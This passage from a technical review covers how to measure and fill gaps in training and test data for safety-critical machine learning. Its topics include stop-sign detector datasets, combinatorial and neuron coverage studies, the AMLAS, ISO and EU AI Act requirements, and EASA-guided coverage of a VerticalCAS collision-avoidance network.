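km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the detector's results on two frames of the same approach. With 180 frames per approach and a correlation of 0.5, each approach is worth about two independent images. The team would need 30 approaches, or 5,400 frames, to match 59 independent images. If the correlation is 1, each approach counts as one image however many frames it contains.

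When a requirement is about whole signs, the natural unit to count is the approach to a sign. If the condition occurs on 1 approach in 10,000 and the car approaches one stop sign per mile, collecting 59 examples would take about 590,000 miles of driving.

Dependence also undermines the separation between training and test data. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists two common mistakes: putting frames from one video sequence into both sets, and recording both sets on the same streets in the same weather. It cites research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two mapping datasets whose training and test drives often passed through the same places. Performance fell significantly when researchers used different places for training and testing.

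The stop-sign example may have this weakness. Its 52,000 images and 43 classes match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public dataset in which each physical sign appears in about 30 frames. If that is the source, the images show only about 1,700 signs. Picking a fifth of the images at random for testing would then split the frames of 99.9% of the signs between the training and test sets, so the detector would be tested mostly on signs that were also in its training data. Assigning whole signs, or better still whole drives, to one set or the other avoids this.

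### Collecting rare conditions

A team can look for rare conditions on the road, search recordings that it already has, simulate the conditions, or generate images of them.

Targeted recording gives real images of the right condition. A team can follow the weather forecast and send cars to known stop signs when heavy rain is due. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the planning as a series of decisions in which each drive should fill as many gaps in the data as possible over the fewest kilometres. But the images may come from a few storms in one region, so the detector may do well in that rain and badly elsewhere.

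Companies with large fleets have plenty of examples of a condition that occurs on 1 approach in 10,000, and their difficulty is finding and labelling those examples. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla had gathered more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving data by early 2026, over 15,000 times the 590,000 miles in the calculation above.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, suggest saving the inputs on which a model reports low confidence, but they warn that some confidence measures become less reliable on rare inputs. A detector that overlooks a stop sign completely may report nothing, and a search based on confidence would then miss the most useful images. Searching by place and weather avoids this, because a map shows where the stop signs are whether or not the detector found them. The system that Abbaspour and colleagues describe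 filters recordings by map data and weather labels, and can also find images that match a text description.

A simulator can produce any combination its developers have built in, with exact labels, including scenes too dangerous to stage. *Adver-City*, for example, is a simulated dataset that recreates road layouts from real accident reports and adds intense glare and heavy fog. Generative models can instead edit real photographs, which keeps the original sign and background. However, a hundred rainy versions of one photograph still show one sign on one street. They fill cells without adding independent signs, which makes it easy to overestimate the evidence. The generator may also damage or alter the sign, which makes the label wrong.

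Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports using synthetic images to supplement real ones, but not yet to replace them. Sorokin and Friedl checked only a few dozen of their simulated scenes against real ones. Li and colleagues and *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* used synthetic weather in their tests. Abbaspour and colleagues describe generative models that produce rare driving scenes, without measuring how well a detector trained on those scenes performs on real roads.

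A direct test would be to train one detector on generated images of rain and another on real ones, then compare them on real images of rain that neither was trained on. None of these four works includes that comparison. Until a team has run the comparison for its own detector, it should keep its few real images of heavy rain for testing and train on the generated ones.

### What standards and the law require

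None of the main frameworks sets a number of images per cell. AMLAS requires developers to justify their data requirements in a report, which may need expert review and statistical analysis. They must log how they obtained the data and record how they checked it. They also need separate data for development, internal testing and verification, and the people who build the model must not control the verification data.

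ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It requires a managed life cycle for each dataset, from requirements and design through collection and checking to maintenance. Developers must analyse how gaps in the data could make the vehicle unsafe, specify countermeasures, and trace each data requirement to a safety requirement. Abbaspour and colleagues list nine properties from the standard: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability.

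The worked examples show that a requirement can be checkable without ensuring that the data covers a risk factor. One requires at least 10,000 images, all labelled. A dataset of 11,000 images with 9,500 labelled fails, but 10,000 labelled images of clear, empty roads would pass. Reviewers are supposed to check separately that 10,000 images are enough for the ODD. Another example allows at most 70% of a pedestrian to be hidden. An image of a pedestrian who is 70.1% hidden fails, but a dataset with no hidden pedestrians passes. A requirement meant to cover a risk factor needs to set a minimum amount of data for each level of that factor, such as at least 59 separate pedestrians who are 50% to 70% hidden.

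The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning in any industry, with parts on terms, measures, management, processes and governance. A team can report on a dataset using the series' measures of properties such as completeness, balance and representativeness, but has to choose its own thresholds. The series is therefore more useful for making reports comparable than for deciding whether a dataset has enough examples of a risk factor such as heavy rain.

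Article 10 of the EU AI Act governs the data behind high-risk AI systems. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and representative enough for the system's intended purpose, with as few errors and gaps as possible. Developers must assess whether they have enough suitable data, identify gaps and work out how to fill them. The data must also reflect the place and setting in which the system will be used. This would be a problem for a system trained only on data from German roads and sold in Ireland.

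These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Most of the technical standards meant to help companies comply are still unfinished.

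Even then, Article 10 will not apply directly to a car. Section B of Annex I includes vehicles and aviation, and the amended Article 2 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* exempts high-risk systems in these products from most of the Act. Instead, the final provisions in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII* require EU lawmakers to take the high-risk requirements into account in the rules for each sector. The maker of a stop-sign detector will therefore have to follow Article 10 only as far as future vehicle rules adopt it.

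### More data where errors do more harm

The properties in these frameworks can require very different datasets. Suppose a team can collect 100,000 training images and heavy fog occurs in 1% of frames. A representative dataset would have 1,000 images of heavy fog, while one balanced across the four fog levels would have 25,000. Salay and Czarnecki propose instead that a dataset should cover the whole input domain but represent higher-risk inputs better, so that the error rate on them is lower.

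They give no formula, but one follows from the expected harm, Σ p(c) · e(c) · k(c), if the error rate falls in a known way as the number of images grows. Suppose it falls with the square root of the number of training images in each condition, n(c), and at the same pace everywhere. For a fixed total, the expected harm is then smallest when

n(c) ∝ (p(c) · k(c))^(2/3)

If an error in heavy fog is ten times as harmful as any other error, about 18% of the images should show heavy fog. If all errors are equally harmful, the share should still be 4.5%, more than four times heavy fog's share of ordinary driving, because the thousandth image of a condition reduces errors more than the hundred-thousandth.

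The square-root rule is only an assumption, and the calculation leaves out what a detector learns about fog from clear images. More images can't help where the fog hides the sign completely, and they can slightly worsen results in clear weather, as they did for drone detectors. A team should therefore treat 18% as a starting point and adjust it after measuring the detector's errors in each condition.

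For verification data, Paterson and colleagues also favour extra examples of difficult but realistic cases, and they don't require the data to be balanced or complete. The average error on such a set overstates the error rate in use. The team can correct for this by weighting each condition's error rate by p(c), how often the condition occurs, but only if it has a reliable estimate of p(c).

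## How is coverage measured, and does it predict errors?

A team that can't collect enough images for all 1,728 cells of the stop-sign example can set a weaker requirement, such as at least one image of every pair of levels. Coverage measures how much of such a requirement a dataset meets. It is easy to compute because it needs only the conditions recorded for each image and no trained model. It would be far more useful if it also predicted where the detector will fail, but experiments testing this have had mixed results.

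### Counting combinations

The measure comes from software testing. Many programs fail only when certain settings occur together, but testers rarely have time to try every combination of all the settings. Most software faults involve only two, three or four settings, as Cody and Freeman (2023) note in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*. Combinatorial testing therefore tries every combination of a few settings at a time.

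For data, the factors take the place of settings. A t-way combination gives a level to each of t factors. "Medium fog in the dark" is a 2-way combination, or pair, and "medium fog in the dark with 10% of the sign hidden" is a triple. The t-way coverage of a dataset D is

CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

where Dₜ is the set of t-way combinations that appear in the data and Uₜ is the set of all valid ones. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, illustrate it with a dataset of four animals:

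| Animal | Habitat | Hair | Live birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| owl | woods | no | no |
| wolf | woods | yes | yes |
| orca | ocean | no | yes |
| otter | ocean | yes | yes |

Three factors with two values each have 12 pairs of values. The four animals in the table cover 10 of them, so the coverage is 83%. The missing pairs are hair without live birth and ocean habitat without live birth. Both are valid, but no mammal lays eggs in the sea, so the dataset needs two more animals to cover them, such as an echidna, which has hair and lays eggs, and a cod, which lays eggs in the ocean.

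In the stop-sign example, rain and fog have four levels each and so form 16 pairs. Adding up all the choices of two factors gives 183 pairs, and the same sum for three factors gives 847 triples:

| t | Combinations | Covered by one image | Fewest images that could cover all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 183 | 15 | 16 |
| 3 | 847 | 20 | 64 |
| 4 | 2,196 | 15 | 192 |
| 5 | 3,024 | 6 | 576 |
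| 6 | 1,728 | 1 | 1,728 |

The last column is a lower bound. For pairs it is 16 because each image shows only one of the 16 combinations of rain and fog levels. A set of tests that includes every t-way combination is called a covering array. For a fixed t and a fixed number of levels, the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. Picking images at random is less efficient. If every cell were equally likely, 16 random images would cover about 135 of the 183 pairs on average, or 74%.

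A coverage figure means little without its t, the number of factors combined. Sixteen images with 100% pair coverage would contain at most 320 of the 847 triples and 16 of the 1,728 cells.

The coverage figure also depends on which combinations the team counts as valid. If glare can't occur in the dark, three of the 183 pairs are impossible, and a team that forgets to remove them can't get above 98%.

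### Comparing training data with data from use

A dataset can have low coverage of all valid combinations and still contain everything that a vehicle meets on its route. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed comparing two datasets directly. Set-difference coverage is the share of the combinations in one dataset that are missing from another:

SDCCₜ(T, S) = |Tₜ \ Sₜ| / |Tₜ|

If T is the data from use and S is the training data, the value is 0 when the training data includes every combination that occurs in use and 1 when it includes none of them. Swapping the datasets can change the value. For example, if a vehicle's recordings contain 150 pairs, the training set contains 160, and they share 138, then 12 of the 150 recorded pairs (8%) are missing from the training set, while 22 of the 160 training pairs (14%) are missing from the recordings.

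The best-known example concerns models that detect aircraft in satellite images of California. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* describes two datasets, one with 21,151 images from the south of the state and one with 10,849 from the north. The model trained on the southern set lost accuracy on northern images, but the model trained on the northern set lost none on southern images. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in slides titled *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, report that the northern images contained 98% of the southern pairs, while the southern images contained only 88% of the northern pairs. Set-difference coverage was therefore 12% for the south-to-north transfer, where accuracy fell, and 2% for the north-to-south transfer, where it did not.

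This is a good demonstration that a larger dataset can be the poorer one. But it is weak evidence that the measure predicts errors, because there is only one pair of regions, and a random guess would have a 50% chance of identifying the harder direction.

### Maximal uncovered patterns

A data collector can't tell from a coverage figure what to look for, and a list of every missing combination can be very long and repetitive. If a stop-sign dataset has no image of high fog in bright light, 144 combinations are missing for the same reason. Database researchers, including Abolfazl Asudeh and H. V. Jagadish, look for the most general description of each gap.

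A pattern fixes the levels of some factors and leaves the others open. It is uncovered if fewer than a chosen number of records match it. An uncovered pattern is maximal if leaving any one of its fixed levels open would make it covered. For example, "high fog, bright light" is maximal if the dataset has enough images with high fog and enough with bright light, but too few with both. "High fog, bright light, low rain" is then also uncovered, but it isn't maximal, because leaving rain open gives a pattern that is still uncovered.

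With a threshold of one record, the animal table has three maximal uncovered patterns:

- hair, no live birth, any habitat;
- no live birth, ocean, with or without hair;
- no hair, live birth, woods.

Pair coverage misses the third because each of its pairs occurs somewhere in the table. An adder would fill the gap. A team can also raise the threshold, for instance to the 59 images that a test with no misses requires, so that the search finds conditions with too few examples as well as those with none.

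The search can take a lot of computation. Each factor is either open or fixed at one of its levels, so the stop-sign table has 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 8,000 patterns, which a computer can check quickly. Twenty factors with four levels each have 5²⁰ patterns, or about 95 trillion. An algorithm can skip many of them, because everything more specific than an uncovered pattern is also uncovered. But the list of maximal uncovered patterns may still be long. If 16 images cover every pair in the stop-sign example, at least 527 triples are missing, and each is a maximal uncovered pattern.

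Factors such as sun elevation have no natural levels. Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021) study coverage for such factors in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*.

### Do models fail on uncovered combinations?

The most detailed test uses handwritten digits. In an earlier paper with the same title as the slides, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 9,000 upright digits from the MNIST dataset and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees, with 10,000 images for each angle. They described every image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region on a map. To make the map, they trained a second network to compress images into a few numbers, plotted the results in two dimensions, and divided the plot into 25 squares. They counted an image as uncovered if at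 least one of its six pairs of factor values never occurred among the upright digits.

| Rotation | Accuracy, all images | Training pairs missing from test | Test pairs missing from training | Uncovered images | Accuracy, covered / uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 2% | 96% / 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 76% / 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 17% | 49% / 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 21% | 31% / 10% |
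| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 25% | 24% / 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 32% | 21% / 9% |

The network did 12 to 31 percentage points worse on uncovered images at every angle. A tester who wants a hard test set can therefore choose uncovered images and expect more errors on them.

The measure is much worse at showing whether a whole dataset is safe. The share of test combinations missing from the training data (fourth column), which a team would naturally check, stays between 5% and 10% while accuracy falls from 95% to 17%. Only the reverse comparison, which counts training combinations missing from the test data, rises steadily as accuracy falls, but those combinations are no obvious reason for the model to fail. The figure probably rises because strongly rotated digits occupy fewer squares of the map, so it reflects a change in the images.

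Most of the errors also occur on covered images. When the images are rotated by 90 degrees, 68% of them are covered, and the network gets 79% of those wrong. These account for about two-thirds of its errors at that angle. At 15 degrees, more than nine in ten errors are on covered images. Rotation caused the errors, but it was not one of the four factors. The map squares served as a proxy for it, and when Cody and colleagues left them out, the link between coverage and error disappeared.

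Cody and Freeman looked for the same link in six small public datasets, on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They trained three simple kinds of classifier and, for each, compared the set-difference coverage of the correctly and wrongly classified test items. The two groups differed in almost every case. They then tested whether metric learning, which transforms the data so that items of different classes lie further apart, would widen the difference. In 18 comparisons, the best of three such methods widened it in 10, made no significant difference in 5 and narrowed it in 3, all on the rice dataset.

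These results are weaker than they look. Cody and Freeman measured the share of training combinations missing from the correctly classified test items and from the misclassified ones, and a small group is bound to miss more than a large one. A classifier that is right 92% of the time has more than eleven times as many correct items as wrong ones, so the shares would differ even if its errors fell at random. That may also be why the difference grew with accuracy. In addition, the metric-learning methods used the class labels of all the data, including the test items, and a team would not have those labels for new inputs.

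The strongest design changes only the training data. In a study presented by Lanus, Lee and Freeman, researchers removed one combination from the training data, trained a model from scratch with the same settings and number of images, and tested it on images with and without that combination. They repeated this for other combinations in RarePlanes, a set of satellite images with labelled aircraft. The table gives the p-value for each factor, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if leaving out the factor's combinations had no effect. Precision is the share of detections that were correct, and recall is the share of aircraft found.

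| Factor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biome (type of landscape) | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Image resolution | 0.0296 | 0.0237 |
| Season | 0.1493 | 0.0383 |
| Viewing angle of the satellite | 0.6406 | 0.2393 |

With ten tests, the Bonferroni correction lowers the usual limit of 0.05 to 0.005, and only biome and hour of day have p-values below that. So missing combinations can harm a model, but whether they do depends on the factor. A dataset with gaps in biome and one with gaps in viewing angle could have the same coverage but lead to very different error rates. The p-values indicate that an effect exists but don't measure its size.

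A team could use this method to decide which factors belong in its table. The method takes a lot of compute, because each excluded combination requires another round of training, and it can only rank factors that somebody has already recorded.

### Choosing training data by coverage

If uncovered combinations are harder for a model, adding them to its training data should help. Cody and colleagues compared a network trained on 9,000 digits rotated by 15 degrees with one trained on 12,000 digits rotated by 0, 15 and 30 degrees. They tested both on 30,000 digits rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The first network had 1,337 uncovered images and classified 73% of all images correctly, while the second had 232 and classified about 85% correctly. But the gain may not have come from coverage, because the second network also had a third more training images, and a third of its training images were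 rotated by 30 degrees, as were some of the test images.

When Cody and colleagues retrained the original network on uncovered images alone, it did not improve. Mixing 50 or 100 uncovered images into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Adding images from the same map squares as the uncovered ones did help. They suggest that the uncovered images are isolated edge cases, which distort what the network learns about ordinary digits. They also point out that they measured average accuracy, which may hide a gain on the edge cases.

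The aircraft research had a better result. Lanus and Freeman report that a model retrained on its original data plus a few images from the new region was more accurate when those images were selected using set-difference coverage than when they were selected at random. Keeping all the original training data may have protected the model from the distortion. For someone filling gaps in a stop-sign dataset, this suggests adding the missing combinations to a broad dataset rather than training on them separately.

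In active learning, a model trains on a few labelled examples, an algorithm picks the next batch for people to label, and the model trains again. This cycle repeats many times. Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, scored each unlabelled item by the combinations it would add, counting a missing t-way combination as 1/t, for t up to 6. One of their methods picks the highest-scoring items. Another multiplies the score by the model's uncertainty about the item.

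They used a random forest to choose the data, then trained a decision tree and a support vector machine on the same data as well. The table gives each method's median result over six datasets, on a scale where the worst method on a dataset gets 0.

| Method | Random forest | Decision tree | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.455 |
| Uncertainty alone | 0.498 | 0.129 | 0.003 |
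| Disagreement among three models | 0.797 | 0.622 | 0.854 |
| Coverage alone | 0.160 | 0.344 | 0.534 |
| Coverage × uncertainty | 0.779 | 0.798 | 0.908 |

Selecting data by coverage alone did worse than selecting it at random for two of the three models. Combining coverage with uncertainty worked well, especially when the selected data was then used for a different type of model. Selecting by uncertainty alone favors items that suit the first model, and adding coverage seems to correct for that by keeping the selection broad.

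The scale exaggerates the differences. In the underlying scores, the combined method beat random choice in 14 of 18 cases, but usually by less than 2%.

One of the six datasets, Car Evaluation, has the same structure as the stop-sign table. Its six factors have 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 3 levels, and it contains each of the 1,728 cells once. Even on this dataset, coverage alone was 0.5% worse than random choice for the random forest, while the combined method, which also uses the model's uncertainty, was 6.5% better. Photographs are harder than this dataset, where a cell fully determines the right answer.

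### Neuron coverage

Another measure, neuron coverage, applies to neural networks, which consist of many small units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number from the outputs of others, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced it by analogy with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Code coverage is useless for neural networks because almost any input runs all the code. In *DeepXplore*'s experiments, a handful of inputs reached 100% code coverage while activating fewer than 34% of the neurons.

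Later versions divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many the tests reach, or count outputs outside the range seen in training. None of them requires a list of factors, which would be a great advantage if a low score revealed untested weaknesses.

Coverage mostly does not predict errors. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) drew 60 random test sets of each size and counted the distinct kinds of error each set exposed. Across four image classifiers and five test-set sizes, the correlation between neuron coverage and the number of kinds ranged from −0.22 to 0.29. It was statistically significant in 2 of the 20 cases, where chance alone would produce about one. A measure of how varied the images are, which does not use the neurons of the model under test, did better, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.39, but it still left most of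 the variation unexplained.

Other studies use adversarial examples, inputs that an algorithm has altered slightly to make the model fail. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images with different shares of adversarial examples. Coverage on a more elaborate measure, which tracks how neurons in one layer affect those in the next, had a correlation of −0.54 with the share of adversarial examples, so sets with more failures tended to have lower coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion stated in its title. A replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), found that generating tests to raise coverage is less effective than methods that use the model's gradients, which show how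 to change an input to increase the error.

Adding an adversarial example to a test set usually raises coverage, but so does adding almost any new input. *Antidote or Placebo* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of causing an error from the effect of being new, using language models from BERT to Llama-2. It compared altered texts that changed the model's answer with altered texts that didn't. The texts that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the others. Coverage also reaches its maximum quickly. With a low threshold, 5,000 ordinary texts activated every neuron in BERT.

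Ren and colleagues found that, in 26 of 33 set-ups, coverage was higher for a varied set of texts than for sets made by slightly altering a few texts many times. A team can therefore use coverage to detect that a large test set consists of near-copies, although comparing the inputs directly would often show this with less work.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object to judging coverage by adversarial examples. A test set made up only of edge cases may expose many faults and still have low coverage, because it leaves out ordinary cases. This is a fair objection to several of the studies, and a low correlation doesn't prove that coverage is worthless as a measure of breadth. But it does mean that a team can't treat high neuron coverage as a sign that it has found the failures.

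Kim and colleagues also found a basic fault in a leading recent measure, which adds up how much the neurons' outputs vary together. Adding tests can lower the coverage score. For example, if one neuron outputs +10 and −10 on two tests, the variance is 100, but two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. The measure's inventors dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the same images changed the coverage score by up to 10.42%.

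A more practical objection to neuron coverage is that it doesn't show which data to collect. A driver who knows that the dataset has no image of high fog in bright light knows when to go out with a camera, but knowing that neuron 4,017 has not been active doesn't help. Cody and colleagues present their digit results as a rebuttal of the critics of neuron coverage, but those results concern combinations of input factors. They support measuring coverage of the inputs but are not evidence for neuron coverage.

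### Why a covered combination can still fail

In ordinary software, a fault that depends on two settings usually appears every time a test combines them, so one test is enough to find it. But a detector that misses 30% of signs in medium fog and darkness has a 70% chance of passing a test on one such image, and that combination then counts as covered.

One training image of a combination is also weak coverage, because a model learns from repetition. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore count how often each combination appears in the training data, not just whether it appears. In a pilot study with several older learning algorithms on one public dataset, uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Standard measures of a factor's importance did not predict which would happen, and adding more data did not always remove the effect. A team therefore can't assume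 that evening out the counts will improve the model.

A failure may also depend on a combination of more factors than the team's coverage measure checks. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues cite a vehicle whose sensors missed street signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of the car's angle, the rain and the direction of the sun. A dataset could cover every pair of these three conditions without containing all three together. The finding that most software faults involve few settings is only weakly reassuring here, because people wrote those programs with explicit conditions, while a neural network can combine any number of features at once.

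Finally, the table may omit a factor that matters. Kuhn and colleagues' other example is a camera that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. Hawkins's six factors include ambient light but not the background behind the sign. Suppose a team adds background as a seventh factor with four levels: buildings, trees, sky and other signs. The number of pairs rises from 183 to 267. If the old dataset covered all 183 pairs but showed every sign in front of buildings, it contains only 204 of the 267, so coverage for the same images drops from 100% to 76%.

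## Can full coverage be shown in a small aviation system?

A table of road conditions can always lack a factor that matters, such as the background behind a sign. This problem is smaller for a neural network that receives only a few numbers, because engineers know all its inputs from the start, so full coverage should be easiest to show for this kind of system. One example is aircraft collision avoidance software, which tells the pilot whether to climb or descend based on the relative altitude of another aircraft, the vertical speeds of both, the time until they are closest and its own previous advice.

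### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects the data for learned components to be both complete and representative, as set out in a concept paper whose second issue dates from March 2024. Slides from the MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) research project, published by EASA (2024), define a dataset as complete if it sufficiently covers the whole ODD. A dataset is representative if its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the inputs in actual use.

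Several objectives in the concept paper concern these properties. Developers should write down their data requirements (DA-04), verify the data against them (DM-07), and confirm that the test data cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness" (DM-08). LM-16 also anticipates coverage of pairs of ODD parameters. The concept paper does not specify what level of completeness and representativeness is necessary, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* notes that there are no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting such objectives.

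EASA is turning this guidance into rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the part of the EU AI Act that includes Article 10 on data. According to EASA, the comment period ran from 10 November 2025 to 10 March 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general framework to each area of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that it was planned for 2026, but it had not been published by September. EASA (2026) also lists a proposed third issue of the concept paper, published on 3 June, which extends the guidance to more advanced automation.

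EASA has also supported research into methods for assessing the completeness and representativeness of data. The MLEAP team found more than 80 and selected about 20 for testing. *MLEAP*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, concludes that none of the tested methods measures either property directly, and that experts still have to interpret the results. An earlier report by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, *ForMuLA* (2023), suggested dividing the ODD into subspaces and checking that each contains enough examples. This was tried on only two factors, mission pattern and operating environment, with the result judged by eye.

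### From 55 million cells to 76,416

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turn the subspace idea into a procedure with a number at the end:

1. **Group parameters.** Engineers merge inputs that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, after checking that this hides no dangerous differences.
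2. **Analyse dependence.** They work out which relationships between parameters follow from physics and which they can only estimate from data.
3. **Remove combinations.** They exclude those that are impossible or that they judge not to be critical to safety, and keep any they are unsure about.
4. **Divide into bins.** Each parameter gets a number of intervals, with narrower ones where small differences matter more for safety. A combination of one bin from every parameter is a cell.
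5. **List the empty cells.** The engineers compare the remaining cells with the data, run new simulations for the empty ones, and repeat until none is left.

A cell counts as covered if it contains at least one data point. Stefani and colleagues require 100% coverage, which is stricter than the pairwise coverage in LM-16.

They tried the procedure on VerticalCAS, a simplified research version of a new generation of collision avoidance systems. It has so few inputs that they skipped the grouping step. They gave every parameter bins of equal width, although they suggest that finer time bins would make sense while the pilot still has enough time to react.

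| Input | Range | Bins | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 possibilities | 9 | 1 |

Multiplying the numbers in the third column gives 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues reduced this to 192,000 by treating two inputs as fixed. The intruder always flew level in their simulations, and they left out the previous advice because it does not describe the positions and movements of the aircraft.

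They then removed cells with two rules. One excludes altitude differences too large to close in the time left. With τ seconds to go, the largest difference that matters is

h_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 53.3 ft/s × τ)

Here 100 feet is the vertical distance that defines a near mid-air collision, and 53.3 feet per second (3,200 feet per minute) is the aircraft's fastest climb or descent. With 10 seconds left, only vertical differences up to 633 feet matter, but with about 26 seconds or more left, the whole range matters. The other rule excludes cases where the aircraft are moving apart vertically, such as when one is below the intruder and descending.

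The rules removed 60.2% of the 192,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues compared the rest with 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations:

| | Cells | Cells with data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |
| Removed | 115,584 | 4,454 | 3.85% |
| Total | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |

The rules removed more than two-thirds of the cells with data. A likely reason is that the simulated aircraft followed the system's advice about 30 seconds before the closest approach and then spent much of the remaining time moving away from the intruder. Because a working collision avoidance system produces few records of the situations in which it matters most, engineers have to start new simulations in the middle of a developing conflict.

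Nobody had collected the data to fill these cells, so the low coverage does not show that the method failed. The method produces a list of the 74,415 empty cells, and an engineer can translate each one into the starting conditions of a new simulation. Running that many short simulations is realistic, so full coverage of this grid is achievable. The MLEAP team already describes the data for ACAS Xu, a related system for drones, as complete. Those data come from lookup tables that list the advice for every point on a fixed grid, and the network only has to reproduce the tables.

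### Are the removed cells really harmless?

Stefani and colleagues write that their reduction discards no combination relevant to safety. The two rules don't support this claim equally well. Excluding diverging aircraft removes 96,000 cells, because half the bins for vertical speed are climbs and half are descents. The altitude limit removes only another 19,584. Most of the 60% reduction depends on the judgement that diverging aircraft are safe.

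That judgement fails when the aircraft are already close. Suppose an aircraft is 50 feet below a level intruder and descending at 100 feet per minute, 10 seconds before their closest approach. At the closest approach it will be 67 feet below the intruder, within the 100-foot vertical limit for a near mid-air collision. The rule still removes the cell, because the vertical distance is increasing.

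Diverging aircraft are also safe only if the network doesn't change their course. If an aircraft is 300 feet below an intruder and descending, and the network wrongly advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft could reach the intruder's altitude about 12 seconds after it starts to climb. An engineer who excludes the cell as non-critical doesn't have to test for this mistake, and so assumes part of what the test was supposed to establish.

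The altitude limit doesn't have this weakness. If the intruder stays level, no advice can bring the aircraft together from beyond the limit, because even the fastest climb or descent would be too slow. Used alone, this rule removes 39,168 cells and leaves 152,832, a reduction of 20% rather than 60%, but it is much easier to defend.

Fixing two inputs is a larger simplification than either rule. Real intruders climb and descend, and if both aircraft can move at 3,200 feet per minute, the whole altitude range matters from 13 seconds instead of 26. The previous advice is also an input to the network, which could respond correctly after "climb" and wrongly after "descend" in otherwise identical encounters. Simulations with a level intruder can fill at most one thirty-second of the full table.

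One data point also gives little evidence about the rest of its cell, which here spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second of time. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. Small networks allow a stronger check, since mathematical methods can sometimes prove a property for every input in a region. Galibert and colleagues report that most such proofs cover only small regions, but that some systems with few inputs allow proofs over the whole input space.

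Showing full coverage depends on having a small number of inputs. A companion system, HCAS, advises pilots to turn. If engineers divided four of its inputs into 100 bins each and a fifth into 20, they would have 2 billion cells, and 1.97 million rows of data could fill at most 0.1% of them.

### Comparing data with a target distribution

Data can fill every cell without being representative. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate method for assessing representativeness. Engineers first choose a target distribution for each parameter, preferably from real operations. If they have no such data, they can use a reference simulation, a physical argument or expert knowledge, in that order of preference. They record the reason for their choice and measure how far the data differ from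 the target.

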